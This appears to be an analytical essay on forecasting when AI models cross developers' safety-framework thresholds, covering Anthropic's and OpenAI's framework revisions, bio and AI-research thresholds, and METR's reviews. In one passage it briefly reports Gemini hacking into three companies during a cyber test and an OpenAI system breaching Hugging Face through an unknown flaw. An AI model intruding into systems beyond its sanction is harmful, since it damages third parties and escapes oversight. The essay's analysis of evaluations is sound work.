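Anthropic made different types of statement about two neighbouring thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its 2026 naming, CB-1 covers significant help with making, getting or using such weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the scarce expertise needed to develop novel ones. According to a Webull news item on Anthropic's risk reporting, the company was acting "as though" its models had crossed the lower threshold. With Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached.

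The phrase "as though" is close to the language Anthropic used in May 2025. Sixteen months after Opus 4, and with much more capable models, Anthropic was still describing how it was treating the lower threshold. A forecaster who had expected the "not yet" in the Opus 4 announcement to lead to an answer within a year would have been wrong.

Anthropic also rated the risk from novel and non-novel weapons as low, although it stressed substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. This doesn't contradict its treatment of CB-1, which is a threshold for capability rather than risk. A resolver therefore can't treat a "low" risk rating as evidence that no threshold was crossed.

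Anthropic also gave one risk a more conservative rating than "very low" because of uncertainty, although it said its arguments would probably still support that lower rating. Someone tracking the rating over time could wrongly conclude that the evidence about the models had worsened.

The reasons for a rule-out can be more useful to a forecaster than the rule-out itself, because she can watch for progress on a named weakness. According to FutureSearch, Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed below CB-2 because it kept making errors of scientific judgement, and in the lower of Anthropic's cyber tiers because it lacked novel offensive capabilities that it could use on its own. A "cannot rule out" designation is much less useful to her, since it could stop being true because of a better model, a better test or a different standard of proof.

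### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made its most unusual statement while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States has to file a prospectus that describes, among other things, the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It amended the filing on 2 November, the date given in National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and again on 10 November. Zinner compared what the three versions contained about faster AI development:

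- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On 2 November, it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. This version also contained the warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated AI research.
- On 10 November, it added the determination that it had met the threshold on the strength of expected progress. It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

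Anthropic had found a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so removing that sentence did not amount to the opposite claim. But a resolver who compared the two versions of the prospectus without reading that model's system card could easily conclude that a current model had crossed it.

The determination was also easy to miss. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported on the same amendment, but was about the share price, the company's losses and its $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. A forecasting question that named system cards and the policy page as its only sources would have remained open.

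The kind of document may have influenced the wording. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is generally sceptical of Anthropic's safety announcements, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This makes an invented determination unlikely. Investors can also complain about a risk that a company knew about but omitted, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose a threshold it thought was close. But FutureSearch thinks that now the shares trade publicly, worries about liability could make the company slower to issue formal declarations.

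Anthropic's policy contains two routes to this threshold. One is a model that could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that a single year brings the improvement that would take two at the baseline pace. Several conditions apply to this second route:

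- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continued, must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

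There is a good argument for counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A developer sees faster progress in its test results only after it has done the research that produced them, so a company that waited for the trend to show up would prepare too late. The argument resembles the one for precautionary designations, but Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, and gave a forecast as its basis, rather than writing that it could not rule the threshold out.

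If Anthropic honestly expected the doubling, it met the threshold as written, even if the doubling never comes. An outsider predicting whether the threshold would be met was therefore partly predicting the company's expectations. Forecasting whether a weather service will issue a storm warning is similar, because the service can be right to issue one even if the storm then turns away.

Anthropic's own forecast is also hard to score. As Zinner notes, the company did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Without a date, no one can say when the forecast has failed.

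### Whether the pace had already doubled

Anthropic might have been able to make the same determination from progress it had already observed. In its August 2026 risk report, it wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's phrase was correct, but it would also have been correct for a factor of 1.2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

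METR published a larger study on 5 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. This is almost exactly the ratio in the policy. METR also thought AI accounted for much of the speed-up.

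METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range that Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a ratio scale, the middle of that range is the square root of 1.3 × 3, or about 1.97. On that assumption, an outsider who knew only the range should have put the probability that the pace had at least doubled relative to that period at about 48%.

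METR's comparison period also differs from the policy's baseline, which is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without significant AI help. If AI was already speeding up research during 2024 and 2025, progress without it would have been slower, and the acceleration over that slower pace would be greater than METR's factor. But if the fastest progress Anthropic observed without significant AI help was faster than the average for METR's period, the factor would be smaller.

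People who knew the evidence well disagreed about it. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic made its determination five days after METR's study came out, and explicitly based it on expectations rather than on the observed speedup. A claim about expectations may have been easier to defend because the observed factor was so close to 2.

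The study's publication gave new evidence mainly to outsiders, since the data were Anthropic's own. A forecaster who updated on 5 November was reacting to facts that Anthropic could have acted on weeks earlier, so she can infer little from the five-day gap about how quickly the company responds to what it learns.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. These measures could slow progress enough to prevent the expected doubling, even if Anthropic was right about what AI could do for its research. The effect on the November determination may be small, however, because Anthropic may have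 already taken the delay into account. According to Tech Trenches, it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing.

### Which statements date a capability

If the developer's assessment is correct, a forecaster can use each type of statement as a limit on the date a capability arrived.

| Statement | What it establishes about the date of the crossing |
|---|---|
| Affirmative finding | The model had the capability by the date of the assessment |
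| Rule-out | The model did not have the capability when the developer assessed it |
| Early warning | The same as a rule-out, if the developer states that the model is below the threshold |
| Precautionary designation | No limit in either direction |
| Forward-looking determination | No limit for any existing model |

OpenAI's statements about biology show the gap this leaves. "On the cusp" implies that the models OpenAI had assessed by February 2025 were below High. The precaution for ChatGPT agent in July does not establish that any model had reached High by then. These two statements alone would allow a crossing in the spring of 2025 or at any time since, so forecasts of July 2025 and July 2026 would both be consistent with them.

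A rule-out also limits the threshold-crossing date only for the model it covers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they release. Clearing Mythos 5.2 on 9 November did not clear every model Anthropic was running. Scoring a question about "any Anthropic model" therefore requires evidence about those internal models, unlike scoring a question about released models.

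Security incidents can show when AI systems had a capability, even when designations do not. KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September 2026 that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, during a test of its cyber capabilities. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two, which is well short of automating an attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face is stronger evidence because it involved a previously unknown flaw. It shows that at least one OpenAI system could exploit such a flaw against a real company by July 2026, whatever level OpenAI later assigned to Astra.

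## How framework revisions change the threshold being predicted

A framework revision is a new version of a safety framework, and it may redefine, rename or remove thresholds. Suppose a forecaster predicted in early 2024 that an OpenAI model would reach High for biological risk within two years. OpenAI changed the definition of High in a framework revision in April 2025, then treated ChatGPT agent as High that July. Even a firm finding that ChatGPT agent met the new definition might not have settled whether the forecaster was right, because she made her prediction under the old one.

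### OpenAI's two definitions of High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each category of risk four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only High and Critical. These are the two definitions of High for biological risk:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | "novice" actors with a basic technical background |
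| How much help | "meaningfully improved assistance" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | not stated for this level | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| To create what | a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Alternative route | enabling an expert to develop "a novel threat vector" | none |

A model could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model that helped experts develop a weak new pathogen but was no use to novices would have been High in 2023. OpenAI included this case because it considered a weak novel threat an early sign of catastrophic ones. Under the 2025 text, helping an expert counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is "highly dangerous", so the same model would be below High. A model that helped novices build a radiological weapon but not a biological or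 chemical one would also be below High under the 2025 text.

In other respects the 2025 definition is easier to meet. Because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, help that people could already get from the previous year's AI models still counts. Under the 2023 definition, a resolver could reasonably have compared a new model with the tools available at the time. The word "anyone" in the 2023 text also seems to require that the help work for nearly everyone with basic training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical LessWrong post, points out that the 2025 text leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices. A model that enabled one novice in ten could arguably be High under the 2025 text but not under the 2023 text.

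OpenAI issued its "on the cusp" warning in February 2025 under the 2023 version of its framework, and made its precautionary designation of ChatGPT agent under the 2025 version. The threshold changed between the two, so they were not steps towards the same threshold. The change may not have mattered much here, since both versions cover novices and known biological threats.

### Levels and categories that moved or disappeared

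OpenAI also changed what the levels measure. In 2023, it planned to score each model's risk before and after mitigations, and to release only models that scored Medium or lower after mitigations. Since April 2025, High has been a level of capability, which safeguards don't lower, and OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards are good enough. The prediction "OpenAI will release a High model" could therefore have meant a breach of OpenAI's own rules in 2024, but now describes a release that the rules allow.

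The categories changed too:

| Category in 2023 | What happened in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI kept it and reworded both levels |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical risks stayed; nuclear and radiological risks became a research category, with no High or Critical level |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement became a category of its own; long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories |
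| Persuasion | OpenAI removed it |

One of the two routes to Critical in cybersecurity became much easier to meet. In 2023, it required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could ever do. In April 2025, the revised framework changed this to "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A forecaster who had given Critical a low probability because of the word "all" should then have raised that probability, even though she had learned nothing new about AI. The other route, through new kinds of attack, barely changed.

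OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Anyone using that version to predict whether a model would reach Critical could have known that the text might change first.

OpenAI's earlier framework rated persuasion High if a model was as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The new criteria limited the framework to harms that are severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that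 many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

The headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) was that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". A resolver could mistake this for a finding about OpenAI's models, but it was a decision about what the framework covers.

### Anthropic's nine versions

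Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them within five months of 2026. When it announced the first version, Anthropic gave the one-sentence definition of ASL-3 that Manifold's question later used. Under the policy itself, a model would meet the low-level autonomy part of that definition if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks.

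The threshold was very clear, but it lasted only 13 months, and Anthropic changed the test for it even sooner. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that its latest evaluations had not used the placeholder tasks in the policy. It considered the new tasks a better measure of the same benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and said the policy was ambiguous about whether the switch required a revision. Anthropic may be right, but a model could easily solve 55% of one set of tasks and 45% of another, and so cross the threshold on only one of them.

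In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they require, and kept the term ASL for the safeguards. It also changed self-replication from a trigger for ASL-3 to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had first described required ASL-3. Manifold's question kept the original wording, so a model with low-level autonomy would still have satisfied it in 2025, even though Anthropic no longer treated such autonomy as grounds for ASL-3.

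The changelog in Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes it possible to follow the thresholds for autonomy and AI research through every version:

| Version | Threshold for autonomy or AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Early signs of self-replication, at 50% success on listed tasks; AI research appears only among early guesses about ASL-4 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint; a new threshold covers systems that can significantly advance AI development |
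| 2.1, March 2025 | The new threshold splits into automating entry-level research work (AI R&D-4) and dramatically accelerating AI scaling (AI R&D-5) |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 3.2 and 3.3, April and May 2026 | No change listed |
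| 3.4, July 2026 | A doubling does not count if overall progress is constant or slowing |

Five of the eight revisions changed these thresholds. Anyone who opened a one-year question about them between November 2023 and June 2026 would have seen the threshold text change before the question was due to close.

Anthropic described the April 2026 change as a clarification, but it could change whether an AI system meets the threshold. AI that doubles every researcher's productivity might have met version 3.0 under one reading, but it might not meet version 3.1, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

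In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only made up for a slowdown in progress. Suppose the fastest progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI was 100 units a year, and progress without AI would now have slowed to 50. If AI brings it back up to 100, AI has doubled the pace, but the pace is no faster than before. A forecaster who had read the April text could reasonably have thought that this would meet the threshold.

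Anthropic almost certainly dropped AI R&D-4, its threshold for entry-level research work, in version 3.0, the February rewrite of its framework. The July version has no such threshold, and its changelog does not list the removal under any version after 3.0. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks after Anthropic hesitantly ruled out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6. A question about when Anthropic would find AI R&D-4 crossed then referred to a threshold that no longer existed, just as the answer seemed to be getting closer.

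The weapons thresholds also changed. CB-1 replaced CBRN-3, but in the July 2026 text it covers only chemical and biological weapons, so a model that helped people build only radiological weapons would no longer qualify. The higher threshold has had three wordings in 14 months. When Anthropic added it in March 2025, it covered models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the wording before May 2026 referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, a model has had to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists to meet the threshold.

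ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic characterised the May change as a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it "revises our threshold". A model could help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, so forecasters should treat the revised threshold as a new one.

Version 3.0 also changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections when a model reaches the chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels in advance, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. Outsiders can therefore no longer count on an ASL-4 activation as a sign that a model has crossed the higher threshold. FutureSearch allowed for this by asking about an "ASL-4-equivalent"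 determination.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any model beyond the point where it set off the ASL-3 tests. The definition would describe the ASL-4 capabilities and a way to test for their warning signs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned this promise.

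A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The post responded that the 2023 promise had also included the warning-sign tests, which the current policy lacked.

Both accounts are partly right. According to its changelog, Anthropic withdrew the commitment in March 2025, seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, on the grounds that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. But in its webpage summary of that revision, Anthropic mentioned only the new commitment, to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. An outsider who read only the summaries would have missed the withdrawal.

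A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. If "reach ASL-3" means a confirmed crossing, the promise did not yet apply. But the more precise version of the promise depended only on test results, and Opus 4's were high enough that Anthropic could no longer rule ASL-3 out. By then, Anthropic had also replaced its fixed tests with an overall judgement, so there was no specific test for the model to trigger. Someone resolving a prediction about whether Anthropic kept its promise could have defended yes, no or void.

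### What each kind of change does to an open question

| Kind of change | Example | Effect on an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | CBRN-3 becomes CB-1, with some rewording | Answerable if the resolver follows the definition, not the name |
| Rewording | "all software projects" becomes "many" critical systems | Can have two answers, depending on which text applies |
| Removal | Persuasion; AI R&D-4 | No report of a crossing is likely, so it drifts towards no or void |
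| New test under the same definition | Anthropic's autonomy tasks | Reads the same, but the chance of a finding has changed |

Renaming a threshold is the least harmful kind of revision, though developers seldom do it without also changing the threshold's wording. A question that requires Anthropic to announce a "CBRN-3" model could now resolve "no" no matter how dangerous its models become.

If a developer rewords a threshold while a forecasting question is open, the resolver has to choose between the wording in force when the question opened and the wording in force when it closes. The old wording is fairer to the forecasters, who had read it, but the developer will report only on the new one.

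Removing a threshold is more misleading, because the lack of a declaration looks like a finding that no model reached it. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had no process for declaring a model High in persuasion. If a question about such a declaration resolved no, a forecaster who had given it a 10% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, whether or not a model had become that persuasive.

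Voiding a question after a revision, as has happened with some survey questions, distorts forecasts if developers tend to revise a threshold when models get close to it. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a crossing this year. She thinks a revision would come first in 60% of the cases where a crossing is on the way, and in 20% of the others. There is then a 12% chance that the question survives and a crossing happens, and a 56% chance that it survives and no crossing happens. Because only surviving questions are scored, her best forecast is 0.12/0.68, or about 18%, even though she believes the chance of a crossing is 30%.

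Developers have reasons to revise their frameworks as their models approach a threshold, since that is when they learn most about the capability. OpenAI, for example, plans to update its framework before reaching the Critical threshold. The timing alone is therefore not evidence of bad faith, but forecasters should still expect revisions at that point.

### Weakened commitments and provisional definitions

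*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had made some commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification. Several of Google DeepMind's changes affected its thresholds:

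- For AI research, the earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The later one refers only to "historical rates".
- For cyberattacks, one shared definition replaced two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks.
- For CBRN weapons, "uplift in reference scenarios" replaced more specific descriptions.

A forecaster could have checked progress in AI research against a number and a period, and the later version has neither.

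A draft of xAI's framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anyone who had predicted this was right about the model, but the final version of the framework, released in August, left those thresholds out.

The evidence of weakening comes from only two companies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves, and that some changes may correct badly calibrated commitments. Their method also rewards firm, specific wording, so a company can lose points for a justified change if it replaces a precise but mistaken threshold with a vaguer one. In an updated version of the study, they contrast the two companies with Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its framework but explained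 its reasons at length.

Developers said from the start that their definitions were provisional. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative". Anthropic's first policy said that definitions of all future levels "would almost certainly not stand the test of time" and compared the company's approach to building an airplane while flying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* noted that language models had essentially been chat interfaces in 2023 and could now use computers and take a series of actions on their own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the company's revision as a sharper focus on specific risks, with clearer operational guidance.

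Some of the revisions improved the definitions. Anthropic's first autonomy test could have triggered ASL-3 for abilities that the company later judged not to require it, and the July 2026 revision resolved an ambiguity that would have made the threshold harder to score. A developer has no good reason to keep a bad definition for the sake of forecasters.

A forecast about a removed threshold is hard to score even if the developer had a good reason for removing it. OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion, for example, does not make forecasts about persuasion easier to score. Explanations are most useful when a threshold survives in a new form, because a resolver can use them to judge whether the old and new versions are similar enough for the forecast to still apply. A question writer can also copy the original definition into the question, but the developer may stop testing its models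 against that definition.

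## Evaluation details that outsiders cannot check

Copying a threshold's definition into a forecasting question protects the question from later revisions to the threshold, but someone still has to judge whether a model meets the definition. A resolver would need most of the developer's evidence to make that judgment without relying on the developer's designation.

### What a resolver would need

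McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. The standard's 28 criteria cover how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that were already among the most transparent, so other developers were probably publishing less.

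| What a resolver needs | What it would tell her | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the test resembles the dangerous work | A description; none of the three reports had a sample question |
| Elicitation effort | Whether a low score reflects the model or the testers | Some basics; none of the three had full details |
| Human baselines | How a score compares with people's skills | Often included, but Google gave none for these tests |
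| Rule-in and rule-out scores | Which answer a result supports | Lines for single tests at Anthropic; none of the three specified what overall evidence would have changed the conclusion |
| Expert judgements | How the developer weighed conflicting results | The conclusion and a short summary of the reasons |
| Dissent | How close the decision was | Little, and usually in summary |

A score is hard to interpret without sample questions. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that such questions could test either knowledge of simple facts or reasoning and planning. The model's 17 correct answers would be more worrying if the questions required planning.

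Elicitation, the work testers do to draw out everything a model can do, can change a score by more than the distance between a rule-out line and a rule-in line. Suppose a model completes a virology task in 30% of independent attempts. Testers who allow one attempt will report 30%, well below the 50% that Anthropic used as its rule-out line for such tasks in May 2025. Testers who count any success in five attempts will report 83%, above the rule-in line of 80%.

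In its October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. It had noted the limitations in an internal report, which an outsider scoring a forecast at the time could not consult.

The format of a test can also affect whether a newer model shows improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A forecast that o3 would outscore o1 would have been wrong on the first version and right on the second. SecureBio published its recommended method after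 the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison on that test favours the model.

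### The biology tests for o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI raised its rating of CBRN risk from low to medium for o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. It concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable novices to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a high rating could have blocked the release.

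Luca Righetti, who later worked on both STREAM and the comparison of the three reports, argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) that the published tests did not establish this. OpenAI had used three multiple-choice tests, and the model performed at or near expert level on two of them. It trailed experts most on the third, which covered gene cloning, but might have narrowed the gap with repeated attempts or better tools. One commenter added that gene cloning is not that hard and that most of the troubleshooting advice is already on YouTube. If so, a novice could make up for some of the model's weakness in gene cloning.

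OpenAI had published enough for readers to compare the model with experts, but it had not stated which scores would have separated medium from high, so a resolver could have confirmed every number and still been unable to decide between the two levels. Even if the model had matched the experts on all three tests, OpenAI could have given the same reason for staying at medium, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure what someone can do in a laboratory.

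Reporting has improved since then. By May 2025, Anthropic was publishing rule-in or rule-out lines for many of its tests. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish such lines for every benchmark and to state what evidence would have overturned their overall conclusion about the model. At least one of the three reports from spring 2025 fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues summarised. None met the criterion on stating what would have overturned the conclusion. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" for judging that a model may have crossed a capability threshold, and Reed and colleagues recommended that it publish more about them.

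Even a published threshold can mislead a resolver. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed an "ASL-3 threshold" for several tests. For the weapons-planning trial, the threshold was an uplift of 2.8, which in May 2025 had been the highest value Anthropic considered acceptable. For the long virology tasks, it was 80%, which had been the threshold for ruling the ability in. A resolver who relied on the label alone would put the models below the threshold on the trial, where the uplift was 2.53, and above it on the second virology task, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%.

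Anthropic listed the figure of 2.53 in the column for Opus 4.6, but it came from a trial of Opus 4 that Anthropic had not repeated. Anthropic now gives ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and saves the expensive trials for weaker models whose safeguards it still has to decide. That is a reasonable use of money, but it means Anthropic has stopped running the test closest to the threshold's wording on the models most likely to have crossed the threshold. In the same report, Anthropic wrote that its models with ASL-3 safeguards "potentially do meet" the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, nine months after saying it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did.

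### METR's review of the automated-research section

Anthropic also had a rule-out line for automated AI research, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it, scoring 0.613 on an internal set of research tasks. Anthropic had set the line at 0.6, the score that the person who designed the tasks judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On another internal set, the model did so well that most tasks could no longer measure improvement.

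Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key domains and was not very close to doing so, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low.

METR spent about seven weeks reviewing the automated R&D section of Anthropic's risk report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring whether research was speeding up. METR also used material from its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

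The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who thought it impossible. METR considered this a significant issue, by which it meant that the problem added meaningful uncertainty but did not overturn the report's main conclusion. It recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting staff state any percentage.

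METR also doubted that the staff were well calibrated. Running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical of people's estimates of how much a model could improve with more elicitation, especially when they had spent little time with the model.

METR rated its concerns about the survey's wording as minor. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 out or in. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily infer which answer the company expected.

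The sample size was another minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large research staff, and all had answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't help with the calibration problem, since hundreds of people can share the same misjudgement.

The 16 were not unanimous at first. Five chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with these five, so it would not have found out if any of the other eleven had misread the question in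 the opposite direction.

One of the five did not directly answer the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought the accurate summary was that fifteen put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

Apart from the survey, METR objected to two steps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic assumed that the risk would stay low as long as AI research was not fully automated, but AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

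METR (2026) would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But it agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested the model was incapable of such research and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the model's release, so a resolver deciding in February from the published case would have had a harder task than METR did in May.

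Anthropic addressed the reporting errors in its reply. It told METR that the employee who had not directly answered "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to describe the software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey, so it dropped both points from an updated version of its review. METR kept its objections to the answer options, the calibration and the argument.

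In August, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident" than before that it had not met its threshold for AI research.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Testing people in a laboratory measures uplift more directly than surveying staff or scoring written plans. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biological laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. These percentages correspond to four and five people in groups of nearly equal size.

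The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time.

Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on a single task, which uses more of the data. They found that AI multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a moderate reduction, no effect and a large improvement. If it is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is normally distributed on a ratio scale, the probability that AI provided "meaningful" help depends on where a resolver puts the line:

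| "Meaningful" means multiplying success by more than | Probability, given the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 13% |

Resolvers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this about whether the models probably gave meaningful help. Neither OpenAI's definition nor Anthropic's includes a number that would settle this, and Anthropic's figure of 2.8 applies only to grades for written plans.

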